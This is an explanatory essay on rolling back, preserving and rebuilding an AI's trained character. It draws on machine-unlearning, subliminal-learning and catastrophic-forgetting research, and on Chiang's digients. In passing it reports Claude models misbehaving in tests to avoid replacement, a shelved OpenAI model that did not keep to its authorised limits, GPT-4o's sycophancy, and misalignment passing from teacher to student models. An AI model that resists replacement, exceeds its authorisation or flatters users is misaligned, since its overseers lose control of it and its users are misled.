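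The damage may also be repairable without rolling back so far. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the main experiment and found that resetting the learning rate to its original high value when the sharp pictures began removed most of the damage. This worked less well when he had corrupted only some categories of picture. The network kept confusing those categories with others, even though its overall accuracy could look good, and a narrow fault in an upbringing might be similarly easy to miss.

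A full checkpoint restores the early learning rate as well as the early weights, so a network rolled back far enough can go through its critical period again. No treatment can do this for a person, and adults who lose their childhood memories to amnesia don't regain a child's ability to learn.

Developers can go back only to checkpoints they saved. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six language models whose developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. The largest model has 68 published checkpoints. Its training before the final stages covered about 17 trillion tokens, so the checkpoints are on average at least 250 billion tokens apart. If the first checkpoint a developer tries already contains the fault, she has to go back to an earlier one and start again. With a fault of character, it might take months of experience to tell whether each attempt had succeeded.

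### Good learning lost with the bad

Blue Gamma wanted to remove a swear word and removed the hill as well. In principle, engineers could avoid this by restoring the earlier checkpoint and repeating the three days without the swearing. This is rollback and replay. Bourtoule and colleagues turned it into a method of exact unlearning in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which appeared in its final form in 2021. They called the method SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". It works as follows:

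1. Engineers divide the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. They train a separate network on each shard and keep the networks isolated from one another.
3. They divide each shard into slices, add the slices to the training one at a time, and save a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, it combines the networks' answers, for example by a vote.

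Suppose a company divides 1,000 conversations into 5 shards of 200, and each shard into 4 slices of 50. It trains a separate network on each shard, one slice at a time. A customer then asks the company to delete a conversation in the third slice of one shard. The company restores that shard's network to the checkpoint from before the third slice, then retrains it on the other 49 conversations in that slice and the 50 in the last one. The other four networks stay as they are. The restored network was never trained on the deleted conversation, so the company has nothing to make it unlearn.

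*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains that the time saved depends on the number of shards and slices. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) adds that engineers can save more time by predicting which examples people will want to delete and keeping them together. A developer planning an upbringing could likewise leave the lessons she is least sure about until last, when they would be easiest to undo.

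Replay works in SISA because the conversations already exist and stay the same whatever the network is like. If d(t) is the next batch of data and U is the training rule, then:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), d(t))

Engineers can remove one batch and use all the others again. In an interactive upbringing, however, the carers respond to what the learner does, so the data depend on the network:

d(t) = C(θ(t))

Here C is everything the carers and surroundings do in response to the network at that moment. Removing one episode changes every later θ(t), and therefore what should have happened in every later episode.

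Suppose a network lies to a customer in March. In April its trainer talks to it about the lie, and in May it admits a mistake unprompted, and the trainer praises it. The engineers then restore the February checkpoint and replay the recorded year without the lie. The restored network receives a correction for a lie it has not told and praise for an admission that another version of it made. It may learn something from these recordings, but they are no longer its own upbringing.

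Some current training is already interactive. In one stage of *K2-Horizon*, a model acts in a simulated environment, a program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. GRPO, one of the methods Liu and colleagues tested, has the model produce several answers to each question and trains it on the differences between their scores. Liu and colleagues point out that the model has little to learn from if the answers are nearly all alike. Two versions of a network could therefore learn different things from the same questions.

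The engineers could let the restored network go through new episodes instead of replaying the old ones. Simulated users and automatic scoring might make this easy. It would suit a developer who wants an honest network and doesn't mind how it becomes honest. But it would give the network a second upbringing rather than repair the first, and the second could lack good things that happened by chance in the first. For example, nobody at Blue Gamma taught the digients to roll down the hill, so after the rollback they might or might not discover it again.

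### Why the same fault may return

The behaviour Coco's owner wanted to remove kept coming back after each rollback. Chiang doesn't give the cause, but each time Coco had the same genome, owner and memories from before the checkpoint, and any of these could have led her back to it. A machine built on Byrnes's plan would also keep its innate drives after a rollback.

Identical drives do not guarantee an identical character. Marco and Polo, two of Blue Gamma's digients, share a genome, but Marco is outgoing and Polo is cautious. Polo was created when Marco was two, and he treated Marco as an older brother. By contrast, exactly repeating the training from a full checkpoint should produce almost the same network. To get a different result, the developer has to change something, but she may not know what to change.

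Engineers met a simple version of this problem when they trained PaLM, a Google language model, in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), the loss suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the data that seemed to have caused it.

To check whether the data alone caused the jump in loss, Chowdhery and colleagues, who developed PaLM, trained on the same data from a different, earlier checkpoint. The loss did not jump, so they concluded that a jump required a combination of particular data and a particular state of the weights. Similarly, a sarcastic remark may crush a boy who already thinks he is stupid but hardly bother his sister.

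Skipping the data does not always help. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a similar remedy on a small language model. Whenever a batch produced an unusually high loss, the researchers skipped it and restored the optimizer to an earlier state, but the spikes returned later. The researchers suspect that the instability was in the weights and the optimizer state, and that skipping a batch did not fix it.

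In the novella, other customers advise Coco's owner to find whatever triggered the change and work around it. Ana doubts that this will help, and the second attempt, which lasted only a little longer than the first, fits her view. The two studies of training concern jumps in the loss, which are numerical failures and not dispositions, but they give a reason not to assume that the event just before a fault caused it. If the cause lies in the state of the network at the checkpoint, a developer could remove one trigger after another and keep getting the same result.

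Liu and colleagues found something closer to this with opinions when they took models that already leaned towards one party and trained them further on a balanced set of answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples made the models balanced, however strong their original leaning, but a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers left them close to where they had started. In some of the sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers could balance the most one-sided models. So balanced training may not remove a tendency that a checkpoint already contains.

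### Traces outside the weights

The restored network will also grow up among people and records that the rollback did not affect. In the novella, a digient named Tibo spends a month suspended, meaning his owner doesn't run him. When he returns, he thinks that last month's trip to the mall was yesterday. His friends tell him about a more recent trip to the zoo, and he argues before believing them. He is sad about losing the month rather than about missing the zoo. A suspended digient loses no memories, but one restored from a checkpoint would also have friends who remember a time that it doesn't.

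The carers' memories can be helpful. After the swearing, Blue Gamma has a program check every training session for bad language, so the restored digients get a more careful upbringing. Without a record of what went wrong, the company would probably repeat its mistake. But a trainer who remembers that a network deceived her may be suspicious of the restored version, which has not deceived anyone, and her suspicion then becomes part of its upbringing.

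The restored network could also learn some of the later model's dispositions if developers train it on text that model wrote, such as logs, reports, code and answers that people have posted online. Developers might try to prevent this by removing every passage that shows the unwanted trait, but research on subliminal learning suggests that this may not be enough.

In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

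1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. It may also mention the animal in answers to everyday questions, according to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026).

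The two-weight network shows how this is possible. In the version where the passport and the fear both use both weights, the network had weights of (0.375, 0.375) after the episode, and its response to fear was 0.5625. A rollback returns both weights to 0. If a request to continue a list of numbers reaches the network as (1, 0), the later model outputs 0.375. Training the restored network to give the same output changes its weights to (0.375, 0). Its response to a frightened customer, (0.5, 1), is then 0.1875, a third of what it was before the rollback. The response partly returns, even though the engineers never showed the restored network a frightened customer, because the number request and the fear both use the first weight.

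A restored network is an especially suitable student, because the later model developed from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this matters. They compared students of teachers that had a favourite animal with control students, whose teachers had none. For each kind of pair, the table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than every control, and the typical size of the increase in those runs:

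| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

Tang and colleagues also tested which property of the numbers carried the preference. They replaced the teacher's lists with random lists in which each number appeared as often as in the originals. In three versions of one small model, these lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference, though a person reading them could not have spotted it.

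However, the effect may be too fragile to matter much in practice. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest when they trained adapters of a certain size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, training raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 19.9% when the opening instructions named a different chatbot. Tang and colleagues, though, found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model.

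A liking for owls is also very different from character. Liu and colleagues studied political and religious opinions, which are closer to it. They had models with strong leanings answer 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or the meaning of sentences, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' opinions in every combination they tested, even when teacher and student came from different model families. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that two other studies found that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student this way.

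None of these studies restored a network and then trained it on text that a later version of it had written. A year of training might also change a model enough to weaken the transfer. Even so, the evidence is good enough that developers should keep everything the model wrote during the undone period out of the restored network's training, including text that looks harmless. They can do this with their own logs, but less easily with text that users have already published.

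### A reversal at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first changed the model's written instructions, which accompany every conversation, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

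The rollback restored the earlier weights and, with them, the model's more balanced manner. It also removed whatever was good in the update, which was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent information. It did not undo the conversations users had already had with the flattering version, or any decisions they had made because of them. ChatGPT could also keep notes about its users, and OpenAI had seen cases where these notes made the flattery worse. Restoring the weights would not by itself remove them.

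Repeating the update with the same rewards would probably have produced the same flattery. In training the new version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. To avoid the same result, OpenAI had to learn from the failed version, and it could do so because the rollback left the company's records intact.

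The second, more recent case dates from September 2026, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI kept the base model, which is the network as it was before the training that shapes its behaviour.

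The public never used the shelved model, so the company would have nothing to restore for them. It could start again from the base model, which is much further back in the model's development than the previous version of GPT-4o was. The new version would keep what the base model had learned from text but would need new training in how to behave. Starting again would avoid carrying over a fault from the later training, but it would not help if the fault came from the base model or if the company trained the new version in the same way as the old one.

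### Repeating a rollback until a test is passed

A developer who repeatedly restores a checkpoint until the network passes a test is selecting among upbringings. Blue Gamma does this openly when it breeds digients. Ana reports any that seem especially resentful, and the company leaves their genomes out of the next generation. Repeated rollback can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because it erases every version except the one that passes.

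Suppose that 80% of the upbringings that begin from a certain checkpoint go wrong. The test passes every good network, but it also passes 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 turn out well and all of them pass. The other 80 turn out badly and 8 of them pass. Of the 28 that pass, 8 are bad:

P(bad | pass) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 29%

The test has helped a great deal, since a network chosen at random would be bad 80% of the time. But it catches 90% of bad networks, and someone who knew only that might expect a network that passes to be bad about 10% of the time. The real risk depends on how often upbringings go wrong:

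| Upbringings that go wrong | Attempts that pass | Bad networks among those that pass | Average attempts before one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 28% | 29% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 14.5% | 66% | 6.9 |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10 |

(The last column counts the successful attempt.) If every upbringing goes wrong, the developer will still get a network that passes after about ten attempts, and that network is certain to be bad. She can't tell this from the final test result, which is the same in every row. But if she doesn't know how often upbringings go wrong, a long series of failures should make her suspect the checkpoint or the method, and trust the eventual success less.

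A second test could help. If it also passed 10% of bad networks, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, bad networks would make up about 4% of those that passed both tests, compared with 29% for the first test alone. In practice, the two tests may well miss the same things. Bad networks that pass are likely to have the faults the tests are worst at detecting, so repeating the process tends to select for those faults. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in trials with users, but none of the tests that decided its release measured sycophancy.

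## Keeping a good upbringing while training continues

A developer who is pleased with a network's upbringing wants to keep its results, but the network's character lasts only if someone keeps its weights or something from which to rebuild them. A person who loses years of memories, by contrast, usually keeps much of their character without anyone protecting it. D.A. stayed warm and sociable after his encephalitis, although his doctors had no means of protecting those traits.

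While the weights stay fixed, a network's character is safer than a person's, because nothing that happens to the network can change it. But companies rarely leave a successful model alone for long. They train it further, replace it with a newer one or stop running it. They can try to preserve its character in four ways:

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a checkpoint | The exact weights | Any further growth |
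| Run many copies | The same character in every copy | Variety, so every copy has the same flaws |
| Train further with some protection | The ability to grow | Exactness, since some earlier learning may still fade |
| Rebuild the character in a new model | Traits that someone wrote down, or that show in the old model's outputs | Whatever nobody recorded |

### Archiving the weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of every model it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some users value a particular model's character even when newer models are more capable. Anthropic also wanted researchers to be able to study old models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved to avoid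 replacement when they had no other recourse, and Anthropic hoped that gentler retirements would reduce this risk. More speculatively, it thought that retirement might matter to the models themselves.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, slightly changed the promise to preserve model weights. Anthropic added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights, and said it would try to preserve them even if the company ceased to exist. Its *Model deprecations* page, which lists the models customers can use, still included the commitment in November 2026. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the original promise a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, though he thought much remained to be done about access to old models.

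Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in use. Anthropic says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, so requests to most retired models fail. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, but the company has not promised to keep other retired models available.

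The commitment covers the weights of finished models but does not mention the optimizer state or the checkpoints from earlier stages of an upbringing. Anthropic may keep more than it has promised. However, a developer who kept only the finished weights could restore the character but could not return to month five if she later found a fault.

An archived network also stops learning. An assistant that a company archives in 2026 will be just as patient in 2036, but its knowledge of passport rules will be ten years out of date. Someone could include the new rules in each conversation, but the assistant would need more training to learn from its new customers, and that could change its character.

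### One childhood, many copies

Good parents have to start again with each child, but engineers can run the same weights on any number of machines. A company could therefore spend far more on a single upbringing than it could afford to spend on each assistant separately. Testing would also be easier, because what the company learned about one copy would apply to the rest.

Copying an assistant also copies any flaw in it. Suppose that 5% of upbringings leave a hidden flaw. A company that raises 1,000 assistants separately can expect about 50 of them to be flawed. If it raises one assistant and makes 1,000 copies, there is a 95% chance that none is flawed and a 5% chance that all of them are. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but only copying creates a serious risk that every assistant is flawed.

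Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. If three separately raised assistants each overlook a certain danger 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies that read the same message will tend to make the same mistake, so all three could overlook the danger close to 10% of the time. In practice, the mistakes of separately raised assistants would not be fully independent, because a company would probably use similar methods to raise them all.

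Every copy of OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o had the same tendency to flatter, so the flattery could reach anyone who used that version. But OpenAI could also replace the model for everyone in about a day, whereas a thousand employees with the same bad habit would each have to be corrected separately.

Copies of a model stay identical only until someone trains them separately. If a hospital and a debt-collection agency each continued training their own copy, the two assistants could develop very different characters despite having the same early training.

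### Why further training erases earlier learning

The ordinary update rule does nothing to keep the loss low on earlier examples, so new learning can overwrite old learning that uses the same weights. This causes catastrophic forgetting, which can be as sudden as it was in the language model that Kim and Choi trained.

Engineers have several remedies. They can mix earlier examples into the new training, or train the network to keep matching the outputs of a saved copy of itself. They can also freeze most of the weights and put the new learning in adapters. A fourth remedy, elastic weight consolidation, lets every weight change but makes it costly to change the important ones. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, introduced it in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss:

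L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new examples. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value when the earlier training ended. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the network's answers to the earlier examples depend on that weight. Engineers calculate it by averaging the squared gradients on those examples. Σ adds up the penalty over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old learning counts relative to the new. The further an important weight moves from its old value, the harder the penalty pulls it back.

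After the lost passport in Oslo, the weights of the original two-weight network were 0.25 for the cue and 0.25 for fear. Suppose the Oslo office can now replace a passport in minutes, so the company wants a quick reply there (a target of 0), even if the customer is frightened. Ordinary training on such customers lowers both weights to 0. Frightened customers everywhere else then no longer get a patient reply either.

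To prevent this, the engineers first calculate F from frightened customers who have not mentioned Oslo. F is 0 for the cue weight and 1 for the fear weight. With the penalty, training settles at weights of (−0.25, 0.25). Customers in Oslo get the quick reply, and other frightened customers get the same response as before.

The penalty cannot fully protect a disposition that the new training directly contradicts. If the company wants quick replies to all frightened customers, the fear weight settles at 0.25λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.125 when λ is 1 and 0.225 when λ is 9. The network ends up between the old training and the new, and the engineers decide where by choosing λ. They should also choose the earlier examples carefully, because F_i measures how much a weight matters to the old answers, whether those answers were good or bad. The penalty can therefore protect a bad disposition as firmly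 as a good one.

### A "hippocampus" for training

Kim and Choi's own remedy protects patterns of input instead of individual weights. After each task, their software goes through that task's examples again and records which patterns each group of weights relied on. It stores these patterns and some averages for each category, but none of the examples. While the network learns the next task, the software shrinks the part of each update that would affect a recorded pattern, multiplying it by:

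f/(f + μλ_i)

Here λ_i measures how strongly earlier inputs used pattern i, μ grows with the amount of earlier experience, and f is the level below which the software treats a pattern as noise. If μλ_i is nine times f, that part of the update shrinks to a tenth of its size.

The language model that had forgotten suddenly averaged 77.4% accuracy after all eight stages with this method, compared with 37.6% after ordinary training. Freezing most of the network after the first stage gave 66.9%.

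Kim and Choi call the recording software a hippocampus. To test its effect, they disconnected it just before a smaller model began learning its fifth task. Accuracy on all four earlier tasks collapsed before the model was a quarter of the way through the new one. Accuracy also collapsed when they kept the updates as small as they had been with the software connected but let them follow their ordinary direction, so the software did more than slow learning. Reconnecting it later did not restore the lost tasks.

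A person who loses the hippocampus has almost the reverse problem. After his operation, H.M. kept many of his older memories but could form hardly any new ones, whereas the network without its "hippocampus" kept training but lost the use of what it had already learned. Kim and Choi's software holds no copy of what the network has learned, and the network answers just as well when they remove the software after training.

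Similar categories were the hardest to keep apart. A model that learned to recognise statements about the city where someone lives, and then statements about the city where someone died, might start to mistake the first for the second. On pairs like this, the other methods mistook between 9% and 40.5% of the earlier examples for the later category, compared with 2.8% for Kim and Choi's method. Average accuracy over all 40 categories largely hid the problem. Something similar might happen to dispositions. A network that learned tact and then how to sell things might slide from tact into flattery while its overall scores hardly changed.

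That is a guess, because Kim and Choi tested their method only on sorting sentences and pictures into categories, and a network could pass all of those tests and still become less honest.

### How long trained values last

Other researchers have measured what further training does to values, although without using these methods of protection. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, began with a Llama model of 8 billion weights that had already trained on 3,000 artificial texts about compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions and writing summaries, and another on 5,000 programming examples. A different language model then graded the answers to two sets of moral questions in English:

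| Model | Compassion for animals | Moral reasoning under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| After programming training | 65.2% | 71.9% |

Helpfulness training removed much of the measured compassion, even though its purpose had nothing to do with animals. After programming training, the compassion score did not differ significantly from the original. Seawell and colleagues think this is because helpfulness shares more internal patterns with compassion than programming does. If so, developers who want to preserve an assistant's compassion should be more concerned about further helpfulness training than further programming training.

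The compassion scores come from only 30 questions. After helpfulness training, the model also scored 33 points lower on the benchmark's control questions, so some of the drop in compassion may reflect a general change in how it answered. Programming training sometimes lowered scores too. When Seawell and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of examples, the programming model scored 30.3% on a larger set of questions in several languages, and the helpfulness model scored 15.4%. Their other figures imply that the original model would have scored about 44% on that set.

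Values can be more fragile than this. Seawell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which ten purpose-built examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training. They also cite 2026 work by Tice and colleagues, who lowered a misalignment score from 45% to 9% by including accounts of well-behaved AI in a model's early training, though later training weakened that benefit.

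Developers may be able to make good conduct harder for later training to undo. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the data in a training run with difficult conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests of good conduct than one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. When they then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the behavior of the model with character training worsened less and remained better than the other's.

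Jagadeesh and colleagues say they do not yet know which part of the training produced this resistance. Bad medical advice is also a direct attack on good conduct, whereas most further training is more like Seawell and colleagues' helpfulness course, which did its damage as a side effect. But both studies found that how long a trained value lasts depends on how developers taught it and on what the network learns next.

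### Rebuilding a character in a new model

Sooner or later a company will want a new model, with different weights and perhaps a different design. It cannot copy the old weights across, so it has to teach the character again. Companies call the deliberate shaping of an assistant's personality character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete method, which works as follows:

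1. Researchers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person that describe the character they want.
2. A teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student model answers the same prompts without having seen it.
3. The researchers train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
4. The student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on these too.

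Maiya and colleagues did this for 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, using three small models from different companies. To measure the results, they repeatedly asked a model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without saying which it had chosen. A judge model inferred the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 answers to rank about 150 traits by how readily the model adopted them.

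The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before the training and 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. The models started with noticeably different personalities, and the same written description made them much more alike. This is good evidence that a company can carry the outline of a character from one model to another, although the judge was the same model as the teacher. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

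The trained characters also withstood some pressure. Maiya and colleagues had the original, untrained model write the first reply in a conversation, then asked the trained model to say more. The trained Llama model usually returned to its own character, scoring 0.95 out of 1, while a version trained without the fourth step scored 0.79. All of these tests used prompts, so they do not show whether the characters would survive another round of training.

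A constitution of ten statements leaves a lot out, and the new model makes up the rest. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". If a company described its patient assistant in ten sentences, the new assistant would also be patient, though perhaps in a different way, and it would lack any traits of the old one that nobody wrote down.

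A longer document leaves out less, but it still describes the intended character. Anthropic warns on its web page for *Claude's Constitution* that its models' behaviour might not always match the document, and says that each model has a unique character. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts, which could help a later developer to the extent that the models describe themselves accurately.

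The old model could serve as the teacher instead. The new model could then pick up habits in the old model's answers that nobody had described, as the smaller models in Liu and colleagues' experiments picked up opinions. But the developer would have less control over what the new model learned, and subliminal learning could also transfer the old model's faults.

### Ten good months and one harmful week

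Deciding whether to undo or preserve training is hardest when most of it was good. Suppose an assistant trains for ten months, and all goes well except for one week in the middle of month six, when a scoring error rewards curt replies to frightened customers who write at night. Nobody notices until the end of month ten.

A network with one weight each for fear, night and bereavement can represent this. An output of 1 is a fully patient reply. Just before the harmful week, the weights are (1, 0, 0). During that week, the network trains on frightened customers at night with a target of 0, and the weights become (0.5, −0.5, 0). The company then corrects the scoring error, and for the remaining months the network trains only on daytime conversations. The fear weight returns to 1, but the night weight stays at −0.5. In month eight the network also learns to be patient with bereaved customers,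 so it finishes with weights of (1, −0.5, 1).

The company could now do any of the following:

| Choice | Final weights | Frightened, by day | Frightened, at night | Bereaved, by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | (1, −0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Roll back to just before the harmful week | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Roll back and replay the good training | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrective training by day only | (1, −0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
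| Corrective training by day and at night | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leaving the network alone would have worked if the later months had included enough frightened customers at night, because later training can overwrite bad lessons as easily as good ones. They did not, and the usual tests might not reveal the problem. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to have a malicious character barely changed their scores on a broad test of knowledge. The company should test how the network behaves in the conditions of the harmful week before deciding to leave it alone.

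A plain rollback is certain to remove the fault, assuming the fault began that week, but it also discards about four and a half months of good learning. If the company had noticed the problem on the last day of the harmful week, it would have lost only that week, and rollback would have been the obvious choice. This is why regular tests of character during an upbringing are worth the effort.

Rollback and replay gets full marks in the table because the lesson about bereavement did not depend on the harmful week. In an interactive upbringing, the lesson might have depended on that week, and some of the recorded lessons would then no longer fit the restored network. The company would also have to pay for more than four months of training again.

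Corrective training takes less compute and keeps all ten months, but the engineers have to know what to correct. In this example, the fault occurs at night, so more daytime practice would not fix it. Practising only at night would not work either, because it would change the weights to (1.25, −0.25, 1) and make the daytime replies overshoot the target. In a real network, the circumstances that trigger a fault may be much less obvious than the time of day, so records of the harmful week would be valuable.

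A correction may spread beyond the situations it covers. In another of Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiments, the model was rewarded for good conduct only in conversations about health, yet it improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. But a correction can also hide a fault without removing it, as Liu and colleagues showed for political opinions with their partial rollbacks.

Corrective training can also damage other parts of the character, as the helpfulness course did to compassion. The engineers could guard against this with elastic weight consolidation, as long as they calculated F only from conduct they wanted to keep. If they included the curt replies at night, the penalty would make those replies harder to correct.

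If a company recognised a bad week of training immediately, its engineers might be able to leave that week unrecorded, so that later training would wear it away while the good months around it stayed protected. In one experiment, Kim and Choi did not let their software record the fourth task. Learning the next task then lowered the network's accuracy by 32 percentage points on the unrecorded task but only 2.5 on the older ones. Nobody seems to have tried leaving a disposition unrecorded.

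For a fault found this late, corrective training is probably the best thing to try first, because the company can archive the network as it stands at the end of month ten and correct a copy. It can then test the copy at night and after some further training. If the curtness returns, rollback and replay is worth the extra work, since it starts from weights saved before the harmful week.

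## Whether an AI's formed character should be undone

Some arguments about undoing an AI's character apply only if the AI has interests, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it in a way that matters morally. If it can suffer, a rollback might relieve its distress. If its wishes deserve respect, its consent matters, and losing its character might harm it. Nobody knows whether any current AI system has such interests.

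A company that restores an old checkpoint can wrong people even if the AI is only a tool. What the AI has learned may be evidence of a crime, and its users may rely on habits that the rollback would remove.

### A request to forget a quarrel

The digients in Chiang's novella clearly have feelings, so the arguments about interests apply to them. Two of them, Marco and Polo, fight over whether it was fair that Marco came into existence first. A few days later, still hardly speaking, they ask Derek Brooks, who is raising them, to roll them back to before the fight. Marco doesn't want to remember it, and Polo wants to be happy instead of angry. Derek refuses, saying he can't do this every time they fight and he wants them to forgive each other. They storm off, angry with him too, and he wonders whether he made the right decision.

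There is a good case for granting the request. Both digients are unhappy, both want the rollback, and they have already tried waiting. The rollback would work at once, and they would lose about a week. Because it would affect them equally, neither would hold a grudge that the other had forgotten. Derek can't promise that they will make up without it, and he admits that if they don't, all three will have to live with that.

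The first argument against a rollback is that Marco and Polo could gain something from the quarrel. Friends who get over a bad fight learn that they can, which may help them with the next one. A rollback would leave Marco and Polo no better at forgiving each other, and Marco would still be the older one, so they could easily have the same fight again. This argument is weaker if the quarrel never heals, because then there is no reconciliation to protect. Derek could wait to find out, since a checkpoint doesn't expire, but the longer he waited, the more they would lose in a rollback. After six months, they would lose six months of everything else they had done.

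Derek would also have to decide what to tell the restored digients. Explaining the missing week might restart the quarrel, but hiding it would require him to lie to them and ask their friends to do the same.

Their consent is a further difficulty. A patient who agrees to an operation can usually say afterwards whether it was worth it. The Marco who asked for the rollback would not be there to judge the result, and the restored Marco would never have asked for it. Advance directives, in which people decide how doctors should treat them if they later lose their faculties, raise a similar problem. Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, describes the worry that someone with late Alzheimer's disease may no longer be the person who signed. However, if consent to a rollback required being there to endorse it afterwards, even a digient in constant agony could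 not choose one. The lack of a later endorsement is therefore a reason for caution, but not for refusing every request.

Marco and Polo may also not have understood what they were asking for. Some people think a rollback ends the later self, and Derek avoids discussing with the digients how their present selves differ from the ones he would restore. Later in Chiang's story, when the two want legal independence, Derek thinks that even digients who could manage large projects alone might be far from able to make responsible decisions about their future.

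The people who decide may also have their own motives. Derek expects that his wife, who resents the time he spends on the digients, would see the request as a perfect opportunity to suspend them indefinitely. Elsewhere in the novella, a company restores old checkpoints of a digient called Andro because it wants a version that will work for a new owner. Unlike Marco and Polo, Andro has not asked for this, so the company can't appeal to his wishes.

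### Drugs that weaken fear

A rollback would remove both the memory Marco asked to lose and the feeling Polo asked to lose. Researchers have tried to remove only the feeling in people, using propranolol, a common heart drug, and hoping that they would still remember what happened to them but no longer fear it. Amnesia can have the opposite effect. Claparède's patient became wary of him after he pricked her hand with a pin, even though she didn't remember the pin.

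When someone recalls a memory, it may become unstable for a while, and the brain then has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. Propranolol blocks the effects of certain stress hormones in the amygdala, and a dose at the right time might prevent the fear from being stored again.

Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, tested this on three groups of 20 people over three days:

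1. On the first day, everyone saw pictures of spiders and received electric shocks with one of them.
2. On the second day, one group took 40 milligrams of propranolol and another took a placebo. Both groups then saw the shock picture once, without a shock. The third group took propranolol but did not see the picture.
3. On the third day, everyone saw the pictures repeatedly without shocks. The researchers then gave some unexpected shocks, which often bring back a fear that has faded.

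The researchers measured fear by playing a sudden loud noise and recording how strongly people blinked, because frightened people blink harder. They also asked people how much they expected a shock.

On the third day, people who had taken propranolol and seen the picture paired with shocks no longer blinked harder at it than at the safe picture, and unexpected shocks did not bring the difference back. The other two groups were still afraid. The first group seemed to have lost its fear even though, like the others, it still knew which picture had come with shocks.

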